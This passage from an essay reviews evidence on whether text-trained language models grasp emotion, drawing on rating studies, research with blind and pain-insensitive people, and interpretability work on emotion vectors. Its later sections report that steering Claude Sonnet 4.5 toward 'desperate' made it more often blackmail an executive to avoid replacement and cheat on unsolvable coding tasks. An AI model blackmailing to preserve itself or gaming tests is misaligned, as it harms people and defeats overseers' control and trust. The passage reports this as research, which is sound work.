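|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | −0.61 | −0.48 | −0.53 | 1.84 |
| PaLM | No | −0.17 | −0.36 | 0.08 | 3.46 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | −0.79 | −0.46 | −0.59 | 0.11 |
| Gemini | Yes | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.18 | 4.06 |

A model can agree with people better than they agree with each other, probably because it has learned from the writing of millions of people and gives something close to an average answer. An average is usually closer to each person's answer than two people's answers are to each other. When Xu and colleagues compared the models' ratings with people's average ratings, the correlations for valence were 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.78 for PaLM and 0.87 for Gemini, where 1 would mean that the model and people ranked all the words in the same order. For arousal, the correlations were 0.64 for GPT-3.5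 and GPT-4 and 0.66 for Gemini.

The results for interoception are quite different. Three of the four models, including both trained only on text, agree with people far less than people agree with each other. The partial view leads us to expect this pattern, in which models capture well whether funerals are bad but capture poorly what they do to the body.

GPT-4 doesn't fit this pattern, because its interoception ratings were about as close to an individual's as another person's were. One explanation is that it had learned from images. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4 had improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most strongly related to vision, including interoception. It counted negative relations as just as strong as positive ones. So learning from pictures what people can see might have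 helped a model guess what they can only feel.

But Gemini was also trained on images, and its interoception ratings were the worst of all. OpenAI has published little about how else GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5, so images may not be the reason. Images are also the wrong sort of input for learning about interoception because, according to *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), data from the body are fundamentally distinct from data about the external world.

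GPT-4's ratings of interoception were also less consistent than its ratings of valence. Agreement among four runs with the same instructions was 0.95 for valence and 0.65 for interoception. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.93 and 0.39.

### What the ratings measure

When the Lancaster questions asked how far "you" experience a word with a given sense, the models kept replying that they had no biological body, so the researchers asked how far "human beings" experience it instead. With this wording, a good score shows that a model can predict what people report feeling. A doctor who has never had a migraine could likewise rate "migraine" accurately.

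These scores don't settle whether the partial view is right. The low scores of three models show that they lacked some public knowledge about feelings, not that they lacked a feeling, and a model could acquire that knowledge without a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' ratings, even though the training supplied only more numbers and no sensations. GPT-4's high score doesn't show that remembered feeling is unnecessary either, because the task didn't require anyone to recognise a feeling.

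Xu and colleagues call valence and arousal "non-sensorimotor" only because the questions about them don't mention a particular sense, and they allow that both could relate to states of the body. According to the theory of constructed emotion, both do, because affect arises from interoception. If so, it is puzzling that the models did best at reproducing people's judgements about these two dimensions.

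A plausible explanation is that people often write about whether things are good or bad, and much less often about where in the body they feel an emotion. *The Language of Interoception* (2025) found mentions of body parts in only about 5 to 10 per cent of posts in a collection of personal narratives and tweets. Those posts tended to be more emotional, even when the writer wasn't describing a physical reaction to an emotion. A model therefore has a fair amount of bodily language to learn from, but much of it may not describe what a feeling is like.

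The gap also appears in models other than the four that Xu and colleagues tested. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) compared another group of models with the same two sets of norms, and these models also matched people better on scales such as valence and arousal than on the sensory scales, including interoception.

A model that can in principle learn a concept from text may also need far more text than any person encounters. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, a predecessor of the models they tested, learned from the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading. Even if text can teach a model something about the heaviness of sadness, a child can learn it much faster by feeling sad.

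### Adding sight

Some models now learn from images and video, so researchers can ask what vision adds to text. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on 2,180 short videos chosen to evoke emotions. Qwen2-VL received the videos, while Llama 3.1, which works only with text, received written captions. In each trial, the model picked the odd one out of three items. The researchers used millions of these choices to derive a 30-dimensional map of emotion for each model, then compared the maps with brain scans of five people who had watched the videos.

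The map from the model given video matched the brain activity better than the map from the model given captions. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that sensory grounding is critical for representing emotion as the brain does. They also report that the video model's map contains finer distinctions absent from the caption model's map, such as one between romance and sexual desire.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grounding, though, because the two were different models from different companies and received different information. A caption such as "a man falls off a bicycle" leaves out his face, the speed of the fall and whether he gets up laughing. The people in the scanner had seen all of that. A person who only heard the captions would probably also have matched the viewers' brain activity less well, despite having a full set of emotion concepts.

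The text model did slightly better on a task closer to grouping episodes. Du and colleagues checked whether the category people most often gave a video was among the three nearest to it on each model's map. This was true in 72.43 per cent of cases for the text model and 70.14 per cent for the model given the videos. Video input brought the map closer to the brain data but did not make it more useful for identifying emotions.

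The study's most surprising result was that the video model's map predicted brain activity better than a map built from people's ratings of the videos. This is a reason not to treat a match with the brain as the test of having a concept. If a better match showed a better grasp of emotion, the model would understand fear better than the people who rated the videos. Du and colleagues blame the rating scales, which they think force people's responses into a few fixed labels. They may be right, but then the result is about how to measure people's knowledge, not about which concepts the model has.

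In *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*, Suominen (2026) gave GPT-4 a more direct task, rating emotional videos and images on 48 scales for emotions and affective dimensions. He compared its ratings with those of 519 people and judged its predictions accurate. GPT-4 was predicting other people's feelings, as the mediator does at work. Neither study gave a model signals from inside a body, so neither tests what interoception would add.

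### Concealed emotion

More recent models are still uneven. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, gave nine models from 2025 a test of 480 items in Chinese and English. All nine were worse at recognising concealed emotions than open ones. In English, GPT-5 scored 60.28 per cent on open emotions but 31.94 per cent on concealed ones, where no model scored above 38.33 per cent.

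One item describes an older employee who calls a younger colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it. The younger colleague asks whether he has specific suggestions. Most models chose "grievance" as her emotion, treating restrained resistance as hurt. The correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction.

GPT-5 recognised 57.60 per cent of concealed emotions in Chinese, compared with 31.94 per cent in English. It lacks a body in both languages, so the wording, the cultural assumptions behind the items or the models' training must account for much of the difference. This is evidence against the idea that the models missed the irritation mainly because they have never had to hold back any themselves. A missing body could still explain part of the shortfall in both languages.

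The results also fit poorly with the partial view, which predicts that models will do well when circumstances reveal an emotion that the face hides, as with the man who whistles while his mother's piano is driven away. But some circumstances reveal more than others. Selling a dead mother's piano strongly suggests sadness, while a curt question at work might express any of several emotions, and people too might disagree about which. A fair test of the partial view would need cases in which people reliably infer the right emotion.

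Lv and colleagues also found that models that recognised emotions well did not always respond to them well. GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy in Chinese but ranked last of the nine models for the quality of its emotional conversation. When a woman described an anniversary dinner that her husband had come home late for, without a present, GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered her a list of ways to communicate. It had recognised what she felt, though users might well call the reply hollow, and recognising emotions is closer to what an emotion concept is for than responding well to them. A model may also console people well without being very good at sorting their emotions.

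### Where people feel emotions

Researchers also study bodily knowledge of emotion by asking people to mark where they feel an emotion on an outline of the body, producing a "bodily map". A text-trained model could do the same task by rating a list of body parts. This would test its knowledge of sadness or anger more directly than ratings of thousands of miscellaneous words.

A model that matched people's body maps of emotion might still have learned only their figures of speech. *A Tripartite Framework for Understanding the Embodied Mind* (2025), a review of research on these maps, distinguishes three possible sources for them: a change in the body, such as a faster heartbeat; an urge to move, such as wanting to dance with excitement; and a metaphor from language or culture. Such a metaphor could lead people to mark the head for an emotion even if nothing measurable happens there.

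English speakers talk about hotheads and cold feet, and a model could use such phrases to fill in much of a map of where people feel anger and fear. A more telling test would compare emotions that have a stock bodily phrase in a language with emotions that have none. If the model matched people's maps only for emotions with such phrases, it would have learned the idioms. If it did equally well on the others, text must also convey where people feel emotions less directly, perhaps through many scattered descriptions of what people do and complain of. Either way, the model would not be able to tell that it was sad from a sensation of its own.

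### A result that would separate the partial view from the strict view

A defender of the strict view can accept all these scores, since she never denied that a model could produce apt answers. If she means only that a concept must include felt or perceived instances, no experiment will change her mind. But she may also believe that a thinker without such instances can use only the phrases it has met to decide what belongs in a category. In that case, her view predicts that the model will do well on situations that resemble its training text and badly on ones that don't. The partial view predicts that general knowledge, such as the link between sadness and loss, will carry over to situations nobody has written about.

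To test this, researchers could write two sets of new cases without emotion words or stock phrases. The first set would describe only unfamiliar circumstances. For instance, everyone in a village keeps a knot in a shared rope for each person they love, and a woman comes home to find one of her knots untied because the person it stood for has drowned. The second set would describe only bodily states, like the sister's heavy morning, without explaining them. Borghi's heartbeat experiment suggests choosing cases for the second set that people do worse on while monitoring their own heartbeat, because they probably use interoception to solve those cases.

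If the model failed on both the rope and the heavy morning, while people succeeded on both, the strict view would explain the results better. If the model succeeded on the rope but kept failing on the morning, even after training on many more descriptions of bodily states, that would be good evidence for the partial view. If it succeeded on both, that would count against the claim that grouping episodes depends on instances. It would also leave the partial view without evidence that the missing feeling affects how a thinker groups episodes, and so would favour the possession view.

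Li and colleagues' method could test whether the model solved the rope case by finding a passage about a drowning in its training text, as a critic might object. Researchers could find the neurons that the model relies on to connect sadness with loss in ordinary stories of bereavement, set them to zero, and then give it cases of loss that involve no death, such as a village that has to give up its rope. If the model failed to recognise sadness in those cases too, but could still recognise anger and fear, it had been using the same knowledge to group very different episodes.

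## What people with missing bodily or sensory experience know about emotion

If people use remembered feeling to sort episodes of emotion, someone who has missed some of that feeling should make mistakes that others don't. Researchers can't test this on a person who has never felt anything. But psychologists have asked people who have never seen a colour what they know about colours, and people who have never felt pain from a burn or a broken bone what they know about other people's pain.

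### Colour in people blind from birth

A woman who has been totally blind since birth has never seen yellow. Yellow has no taste or sound, so nearly everything she knows about it comes from what people say. She is in roughly the same position with "yellow" as a text-trained model is with "heavy", except that her interoception is intact and she can hear, touch and feel many other things.

Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, asked 48 college students to rank 36 pairs of colour names by similarity. Sixteen had been blind from birth, 16 had gone blind later, at an average age of about 15, and 16 could see. Marmor then used multidimensional scaling, which places the names on a map so that similar ones lie close together. The sighted students' map was a circle in rainbow order, with violet next to red. The map for students blind from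 birth was also a circle, in almost the same order, but with gold and yellow swapped, and purple and violet swapped.

The circle fits the blind group as a whole better than it fits its individual members. It accounted for more than half of the variation in every sighted student's judgements, but did so for only seven of the 16 students blind from birth. In all three groups, students with higher verbal intelligence fitted their group's map better, so some of the differences in fit may come from the difficulty of ranking 36 pairs of words.

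Most of the students blind from birth said they hadn't thought of the rainbow or a colour wheel during the task, and their colour circle was no worse than that of the few who had. They had learned about colours from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress for sighted people.

Marmor's result was a surprise because Shepard and Cooper had earlier tested six blind adults and found only two loose clusters, one of warm colours and one of cool. *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992) reports that all their totally blind participants fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. Marmor suggests that six people may have been too few to show how much blind people's knowledge varies, or that the two groups differed in age.

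Shepard and Cooper also tested colour-blind people, who can see some colours but confuse others. Given only the colour names, these participants produced the normal circle, so they knew about the difference between red and green even though they could not see it. When they saw the colours themselves, the circle collapsed along the line from red to green.

One participant was a rod monochromat, a person whose eyes register light and dark but no colour. Their experience was close to Mary's in the black-and-white room, and their judgements roughly matched those of people with normal colour vision. This is only one person, but the result suggests that seeing shades of grey may help someone make sense of what others say about red and green.

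Blind people also share some associations that seem to come straight from the senses. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age agree with sighted people that red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly. Language can apparently pass on part of such an association.

### Which facts about colour are hard to learn from words

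Marmor distinguishes knowing how colour words relate to each other from knowing which things they apply to. If a woman born blind suddenly gained sight, she couldn't pick out the red cup, however well she had ranked colour names.

Her knowledge also has gaps that sight would have filled. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Someone can know that strawberries and cherries are both red without grouping them for that reason. This matters for emotion because grouping is a large part of what a concept is for.

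Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has studied why blind people know some facts about colour and not others. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by the group in which all the sighted participants, but only half of the blind ones, called bananas yellow and polar bears white. Yet *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) reports that blind and sighted people largely agree about how far colour varies within a category. Both groups think two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars. They also drew very similar conclusions about invented objects, which neither group had seen or read about.

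A person can work out why stop signs need to look alike, but not that bananas are yellow. Hauptman and colleagues tested this explanation by asking 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. They paired objects of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, where having many colours would serve the purpose of only one of them. Both groups said the fairy tale book would have more colours, by a similar margin. A sighted participant explained that "the ones we own are colorful", while a blind participant said that colours grab a child's attention.

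The researchers gave the same task to GPT-4. They describe the version they used as trained only on text, although Xu and colleagues counted GPT-4 among the models that had also learned from images. They compared how far apart each group placed the two objects in a pair. The model's differences had a correlation of 0.60 with blind people's and 0.23 with sighted people's, and the second was too low to rule out chance. On this measure, the model was more like people who had learned about colour from language than people who had learned by looking. But its explanation of its answer about the manual included the words "most I've seen", which suggests that it was copying how sighted people write about manuals. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model reasons about purposes or relies on a very large memory.

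If knowledge of emotion works the same way, people should find it easier to learn from words why a loss makes someone sad than where in the body sadness feels heavy. They can reason about the first, but the second is closer to an arbitrary fact, like the colour of a banana. A model could have different gaps, because it can store far more arbitrary facts than a person can. For example, GPT-4 correctly gives the colour of axolotls (a type of salamander) as pink, a fact many sighted people have never had reason to learn.

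### Where blind people feel emotions

Giraud, Marelli and Nava (2023), in *Embodied language of emotions*, asked blind people where in the body they feel emotions. They telephoned 126 Italians and named 15 emotional states, including anger, envy, pride and calm. Participants thought about how each state felt, recalling past episodes if that helped, and said where they felt it. Their answers covered 14 locations, including the head, chest, hands and "the whole body". The researchers expected people who couldn't see how others express emotion to rely more on language.

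They compared the answers with a model built from Italian text, which represents each word as a vector. The link between an emotion and a body part is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine between two words' vectors is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If Italians often write "rage" and "hands" in similar contexts, the cosine for that pair will be fairly high. The researchers then checked whether participants named a body part more often for an emotion when the cosine for that pair was higher.

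| Group | People | Correlation with the text model | Mixed model: *p*-value for difference from sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 31 | 0.29 | – |
| Blind from birth | 31 | 0.38 | 0.003 |
| Blind later | 32 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Partial sight | 32 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

All three groups with impaired sight matched the text model more closely than the sighted group did, and the differences among those three groups were too small to be reliable. The last column comes from a mixed model, which accounts for people mentioning some body parts and emotions more than others. In that model, only people blind from birth differed reliably from the sighted group. People with partial sight had the highest simple correlation but showed no sign of a difference in the mixed model. The claim that language matters most to people blind from birth therefore depends on the mixed model.

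The correlations are also modest. Squaring them shows that the text model accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation for sighted people and 14 per cent for people blind from birth. The two groups' answers resembled each other much more closely, with every correlation above 0.79. For example, people blind from birth placed anger in much the same parts of the body as sighted people did. This agreement suggests that vision plays only a small role in locating emotions in the body, although Giraud and colleagues conclude that it plays an essential role in constructing felt emotion.

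All the participants could feel their own bodies, which may explain why they agreed. Giraud and colleagues cite research in which blind people were more accurate than sighted people at perceiving their own heartbeat, so the blind participants may have had better interoception than the sighted ones. A man born blind who says he feels anger in his hands may have learned this by noticing his hands when he was angry. Or the participants may have agreed because they shared a language whose patterns this rather simple text model only partly captured. The study can't separate these explanations, because it included no one who knew emotion words but lacked bodily feeling.

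### Other people's pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are closer to a text-trained model, because they lack a bodily feeling. They can break an ankle without feeling pain, but they know what it is to suffer over a loss or a quarrel. Pain isn't usually classed as an emotion, but "painful" was the closest to an emotion word among Chalmers's examples.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger and colleagues studied how patients who cannot feel pain judge pain in others. The patients' ratings of painful situations described in words did not differ from those of people who feel pain, and they were about as ready to infer pain from a face. But when they watched video clips of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, they rated the events as less painful, their ratings varied more, and they found the clips less upsetting.

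So not feeling pain did affect the patients' judgement, but only in one task. A description such as "she shut her fingers in the car door" gives the relevant details, and the patients had probably heard all their lives which accidents hurt. They could also learn to recognise a face in pain. When a clip had neither a description nor a face in pain, they had to estimate the pain from the event alone, and they tended to underestimate it. Similarly, a defender of the partial view would expect the mediator who has never been jealous to do well with most clients but misjudge those who give her the fewest cues.

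A defender of the possession view could answer that the patients knew these events were painful and only misjudged how much. Someone who underrates the pain of childbirth still has the concept of pain. The defender could add that a text-trained model gets only descriptions, and that the patients did as well as anyone when given those. But the patients' success with descriptions may have depended on other feelings they did have.

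Some evidence suggests this. Among the patients, those with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, while empathy made no such difference among people who feel pain. Science News, in *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, reports a later brain-imaging study in which Danziger suggested that patients may relate the physical pain they see to emotional pain they have felt. If he is right, the patients still drew on feeling, using emotional pain in place of physical pain.

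In that study, patients and other people looked at pictures of a finger caught in a pair of shears and of a face in pain. *Can we share a pain we never felt?* (2009), a talk on the same research, reports that the patients' responses were normal in the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex. These two regions are active when people feel pain themselves, and many researchers had taken the regions' response to someone else's pain as a re-enactment of the observer's own pain, which these patients had never felt. The groups differed in regions along the brain's midline, where activity rose with empathy in the patients but had little relation to it in other people.

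In a smaller experiment, according to Health Imaging, Tim Salomons and colleagues applied painful stimuli to the hands of two people who cannot feel pain and four who can. The four rated the pain at 3.2 out of 10 on average. The two reported none, yet the brain regions that usually respond to pain were active in them too. With only six participants, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the groups, but it does show that activity in these regions doesn't prove that someone is in pain.

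Brain damage seems to affect how people judge others' pain more than never having felt pain does. In *Anterior insular cortex is necessary for empathetic pain perception*, Gu, Gao and colleagues studied patients with damage to the anterior insula or the anterior cingulate cortex, and concluded that perceiving others' pain requires the anterior insula. The insula also helps to represent the state of the body. So people may be able to judge pain without ever having felt it, but not without part of the brain's system for representing the body. A text-trained model has neither the experience of pain nor such a system. But damage to the insula may also disrupt other abilities, so the patients' difficulty may not come from a problem with representing the body.

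### Alexithymia and autonomic failure

People with alexithymia find it difficult to identify and describe their own feelings as emotions. A woman with alexithymia might notice a tight stomach before an exam and again after a quarrel with her sister, and call it a stomach ache both times. Her body still responds and her brain still receives its signals, but she cannot sort the two episodes into anxiety and anger, at least in her own case.

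In *More than labels*, Lee and Satpute (2024) suggest two explanations, which could both be true. She may have trouble retrieving emotion words in general, or her representations of what particular words mean may be imprecise. If she has trouble retrieving words, she could still have an ordinary concept of anxiety and easily recognise it in a friend who keeps checking his phone for exam results. She would then fail the recognition test but pass the inference test. If her representations are imprecise, she should also confuse anxiety and anger in other people.

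Lee and Satpute also link alexithymia to growing up without hearing people use emotion words. Like semantic dementia, such cases only tell us about people who have instances of an emotion but lack the words for it. To learn about words without instances, we would need to study people whose alexithymia comes from weak bodily feeling. If such a person could explain why a stranger was sad but couldn't recognise sadness from a description of heavy limbs, her concept would have the same gap that a model's concept would have according to the partial view.

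In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that regulate the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate, usually in middle age or later. If a patient hears a noise behind her in a dark street, her pulse may hardly change and her palms may stay dry. According to the later version of Barrett's theory, her brain can still predict a pounding heart from past experience, but her heart no longer responds as predicted.

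Such a patient has lost part of the bodily feedback in new episodes of fear, but she remembers decades of old ones. If she still understood fear perfectly well, that would show that a person can keep the concept without this feedback, but not that she could have acquired it without ever having had the feedback. A decline in her understanding would be more surprising, since it would mean that remembered fear can't maintain the concept without fresh episodes. She can presumably still feel hungry or short of breath, so she also keeps much of her interoception.

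### What the brain does with the word "anger"

Even in people with ordinary bodies and histories, it is hard to tell whether bodily content is part of an emotion concept or just comes to mind with the word. Lee and Satpute scanned the brains of 25 people as they read ten emotion words, including "anger", "guilt", "calm" and "pride". Participants saw each word eight times and rated how pleasant or how good it was. The researchers did not try to make them feel the emotions.

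The scans came from two runs. If "anger" has a distinctive pattern of brain activity, its pattern in one run should resemble its pattern in the other more than it resembles the pattern for "guilt". Lee and Satpute found such patterns in many parts of the brain, which they divided into 27 regions. In 21 of them, the pattern in one run still predicted the pattern in the other after controlling for word length and how pleasant participants had rated the word. These included regions around the postcentral gyrus, the main area for touch and other bodily sensations.

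We would expect this if reading "anger" partly re-enacts past anger, as Lee and Satpute suggest. But the strongest pattern was in a visual region, where the standardised coefficient, which measures how well one run predicted the other, was 0.35. It was between 0.21 and 0.32 in the regions that included the postcentral gyrus. Part of the visual pattern could come from how the words look, because "guilt" and "pride" have the same number of letters but different shapes. Similarly, some activity in the bodily regions might come from rolling the trackball to about the same place each time the same word appeared. Controlling for the ratings should have removed much of this effect, though perhaps not all.

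Lee and Satpute acknowledge that they had no scans of people feeling the emotions, so they can't say whether seeing the word "anger" produces the same brain pattern as feeling anger. They also had no ratings of arousal. Research on pain is another reason for caution, since regions associated with a feeling can be active in people who have never had it.

Suppose, though, that the pattern does come from remembered anger. A man who learned the word "pride" from a school song may hear the tune in his head whenever he reads the word, and a scanner might detect the associated brain activity. But if he forgot the song, he would presumably still count the same episodes as pride, so the tune fails the test that the sister's knowledge about loss passed. Bodily activity could likewise regularly accompany the word without affecting how anyone uses it, whereas two-system theories require it to affect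 that use.

Scans alone can't settle this, but interfering with the activity could. Giraud and colleagues describe an experiment in which magnetic pulses disrupted the part of the right somatosensory cortex that represents the face. People became worse at telling expressions apart, though they could still tell whose face it was. This suggests that people use bodily representations to recognise expressions, and that the activity doesn't merely accompany recognition. But the participants were looking at faces, and someone might use her own face to read a smile without using it to understand a letter. Researchers could repeat the experiment with written cases, such as the man who whistles as his mother's piano leaves and the woman who wakes up heavy. If the pulses impaired judgements only about the woman, that would mean people use bodily content to understand some cases but not others.

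### From one missing feeling to all of them

Each of these people lacks some experience but has a great deal of other experience to draw on. The pain-insensitive patients, for example, may have judged other people's pain by recalling their own distress. A person may understand emotion well without sight, without pain or without a racing pulse, but it doesn't follow that someone who lacked all three would understand it.

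Colour is the closest case to the total absence of experience we want to study, because people born blind have never seen it. Many of them know how colours relate to each other and can draw sensible conclusions about the colours of things nobody has described to them. Anyone who says that a word can't belong to a concept unless it binds instances of that very kind must therefore either deny that people born blind have any concept of red or explain why emotion is different. But the blind students who learned about red from talk of rubies already knew from their other senses what it is for two things to be alike, or for one quality to shade into another, as warm does into hot. A text-trained model had no such experience when it learned the word "similar".

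There are other differences too. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language instead, which may give them extra resources for understanding what they hear. Everyone in these studies also learned to talk from people who could see what they were doing and correct them immediately.

A person with no interoception at all probably couldn't live long enough to learn a word, because the brain relies on signals from the body to regulate breathing, temperature and blood pressure. So even someone who reported no bodily sensations would still have some interoception.

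So no human case can refute the weaker principle that verbal knowledge counts only in a thinker who also has some embodied instances. People born blind and people who can't feel pain both have some, so their success is what we would expect if the principle were true. We could test it only on a thinker with words and no embodied instances, and so far the only candidates are machines.

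## Whether described episodes or a model's own states could serve as instances

Two things might count as instances of emotion for a model trained only on text. One is the huge number of emotional episodes that people describe in its training data. The other is the model's own internal states when it deals with a funeral, a threat or a deadline. If either counts, the model has more than words for emotions.

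### Messages, reviews and novels

People perceive emotion through writing, although a newspaper report of a quarrel seems to be neither a felt episode nor a perceived one. The woman who moved abroad can see her father's sadness in his slack face on a video call, or hear it in his flat voice on the phone. If he sends her a message instead, "I've put your coat in the attic", she may be just as sure that he is sad. Someone who defends the strict view but accepts the face and the voice as ways of perceiving emotion needs a reason to reject the message.

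She could distinguish expressions of emotion from reports of it. The father wrote his message because he was sad, so the message is part of the episode, just as his slack face is. A biographer's sentence that he was sad that winter only reports the episode. But training text contains many expressions too. When a customer types a furious review, the typing is as much a part of his anger as slamming a door would be. A model trained on such reviews has been exposed to parts of many angry episodes, though never to a whole one.

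She might also require a live exchange. On Gendron and Barrett's account of emotion perception, two people keep adjusting their predictions about each other as their faces, voices and movements change. Nothing a model predicts during training can change what the customer writes next. But by that standard, a woman reading her dead grandmother's letters doesn't perceive the grief in them either, which seems an odd conclusion.

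Reports have a weaker claim than expressions to count as instances of an emotion, and fiction has the weakest, since nobody felt the grief in a novel. If a description could be an instance, a model could supply itself with instances by writing stories, and its concept of grief would never have to fit an episode it hadn't made up. People also learn from reports, for instance that some people are afraid of clowns, but constructionists count this as knowledge about fear, not as another episode of it. It seems best to treat what a model learns from reports the same way.

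So text gives the model many reports and some fragments of instances. A defender of the strict view can still say that the model can connect these only through the emotion words people attach to them. Researchers can test that claim by removing the words.

### How Sofroniew and colleagues found 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics such as an eviction notice or a neighbour's new fence. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, and to convey the emotion through actions, physical sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting.

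The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, starting from the fiftieth token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For each emotion *e* they calculated a vector:

*v*(*e*) = *m*(*e*) − *m*

Here *m*(*e*) is the average activity over the 1,200 stories for that emotion, and *m* is the average over all the emotions. The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so subtracting *m* removes most of the activity due to topics such as fences and evictions. For sadness, this leaves the activity that the sad stories share with each other but not with the smug ones. The researchers also removed the main patterns of activity that appeared when the model processed unemotional dialogues.

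The word "sad" partly determined which stories were grouped together here, because the model wrote them in response to that word. But the resulting vector is also active on text the model did not write, such as a user's message saying that his dog died that morning and he doesn't know what to do with the dog's things. It also makes words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely" more likely in the model's output.

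In another test, a user cheerfully reports that all his pain is gone after a dose of Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, activity along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers of the model. The message contains no words expressing fear, and the user isn't frightened. The model must have connected fear with the danger itself, which is closer to grouping situations than grouping phrases.

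Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model trained only to predict text. He generated 205,200 new stories with Claude and read 300 of them. All but two clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none used the banned word. In ordinary documents that contained a vector's emotion word, the vector was most active on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time. But more than half of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own, so the peaks are a poor guide to what a vector stands for.

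### Valence, arousal and whose emotion it is

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the directions along which the 171 vectors differ most. The first accounted for 26 per cent of the variation and ran roughly from panic to joy. For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in an earlier study, positions along it correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. The second direction accounted for 15 per cent and correlated at 0.66 with human ratings of arousal. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in three other models.

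The researchers were not surprised, and they expected much simpler methods to produce a similar map from the emotion words alone. Hollowell partly confirmed this when he found much of the arrangement in the fixed vectors Gemma uses for words before it processes any context. Arousal was the exception, with a correlation with human ratings of only 0.18 at that stage, rising to 0.67 in later layers. He did not count arousal as replicated, because the higher correlation held only in those layers and with all 171 emotions. The map is therefore weaker evidence than the Tylenol test that a model groups episodes.

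The vectors' activity also depends on whose emotion is at issue. If a text says that one friend is calm and another is anxious, and later refers to the calm one as "her", the "calm" vector becomes active again at that word. In a conversation, the model represents the current speaker's emotion along one set of directions and the other party's along a different set, whether the speakers are a user and an AI assistant or two people in a story.

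The researchers did not find a lasting emotional state. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the model can use earlier text to determine how someone felt when that is relevant. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect emotions that a character has but isn't expressing. It did well on test dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded mostly to passages with little emotion. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training data.

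### Turning desperation up and down

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering the model, which meant adding the vectors to its internal activity or subtracting them. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The table shows how often the model blackmailed him.

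| Steering | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |

Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Steering slightly toward anger increased blackmail, but steering strongly toward it made the model tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage. In programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly, steering from one extreme of the "desperate" vector to the other raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to 70 per cent. In one example with milder steering, the model cheated even though its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

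The researchers call these effects "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of emotional people and caused by representations of emotion concepts. They claim that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence what it does, but not that it feels anything. They also point out that it has no heartbeat or hormones and no single point of view from which it has emotions.

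Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also trained to act as an assistant, so its behaviour in these tests does not come from text prediction alone. The blackmail test used an earlier, unreleased version of the model. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, attributes the vectors to the first stage of training, on text, and says that the later stage changed when they are active. For example, it made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active. Hollowell's results with Gemma support the claim about the first stage, at least for the general arrangement of the vectors.

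### Is a burst of "desperate" an episode of desperation?

The best candidate for an instance of an emotion in the model itself comes from a long programming session. The "desperate" vector became active as the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens, a large part of its allowance, and still had work to do. The episode concerns the model's own situation and includes a cause, an internal state and an effect on what the model does next.

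But the same vector is active when the model processes an email in which the unfaithful executive begs a colleague to keep his secret. If the vector's activity were an instance of desperation in the model, the model would be desperate whenever it read about a desperate person. A more natural interpretation is that the model applies one concept to both the executive and its own situation.

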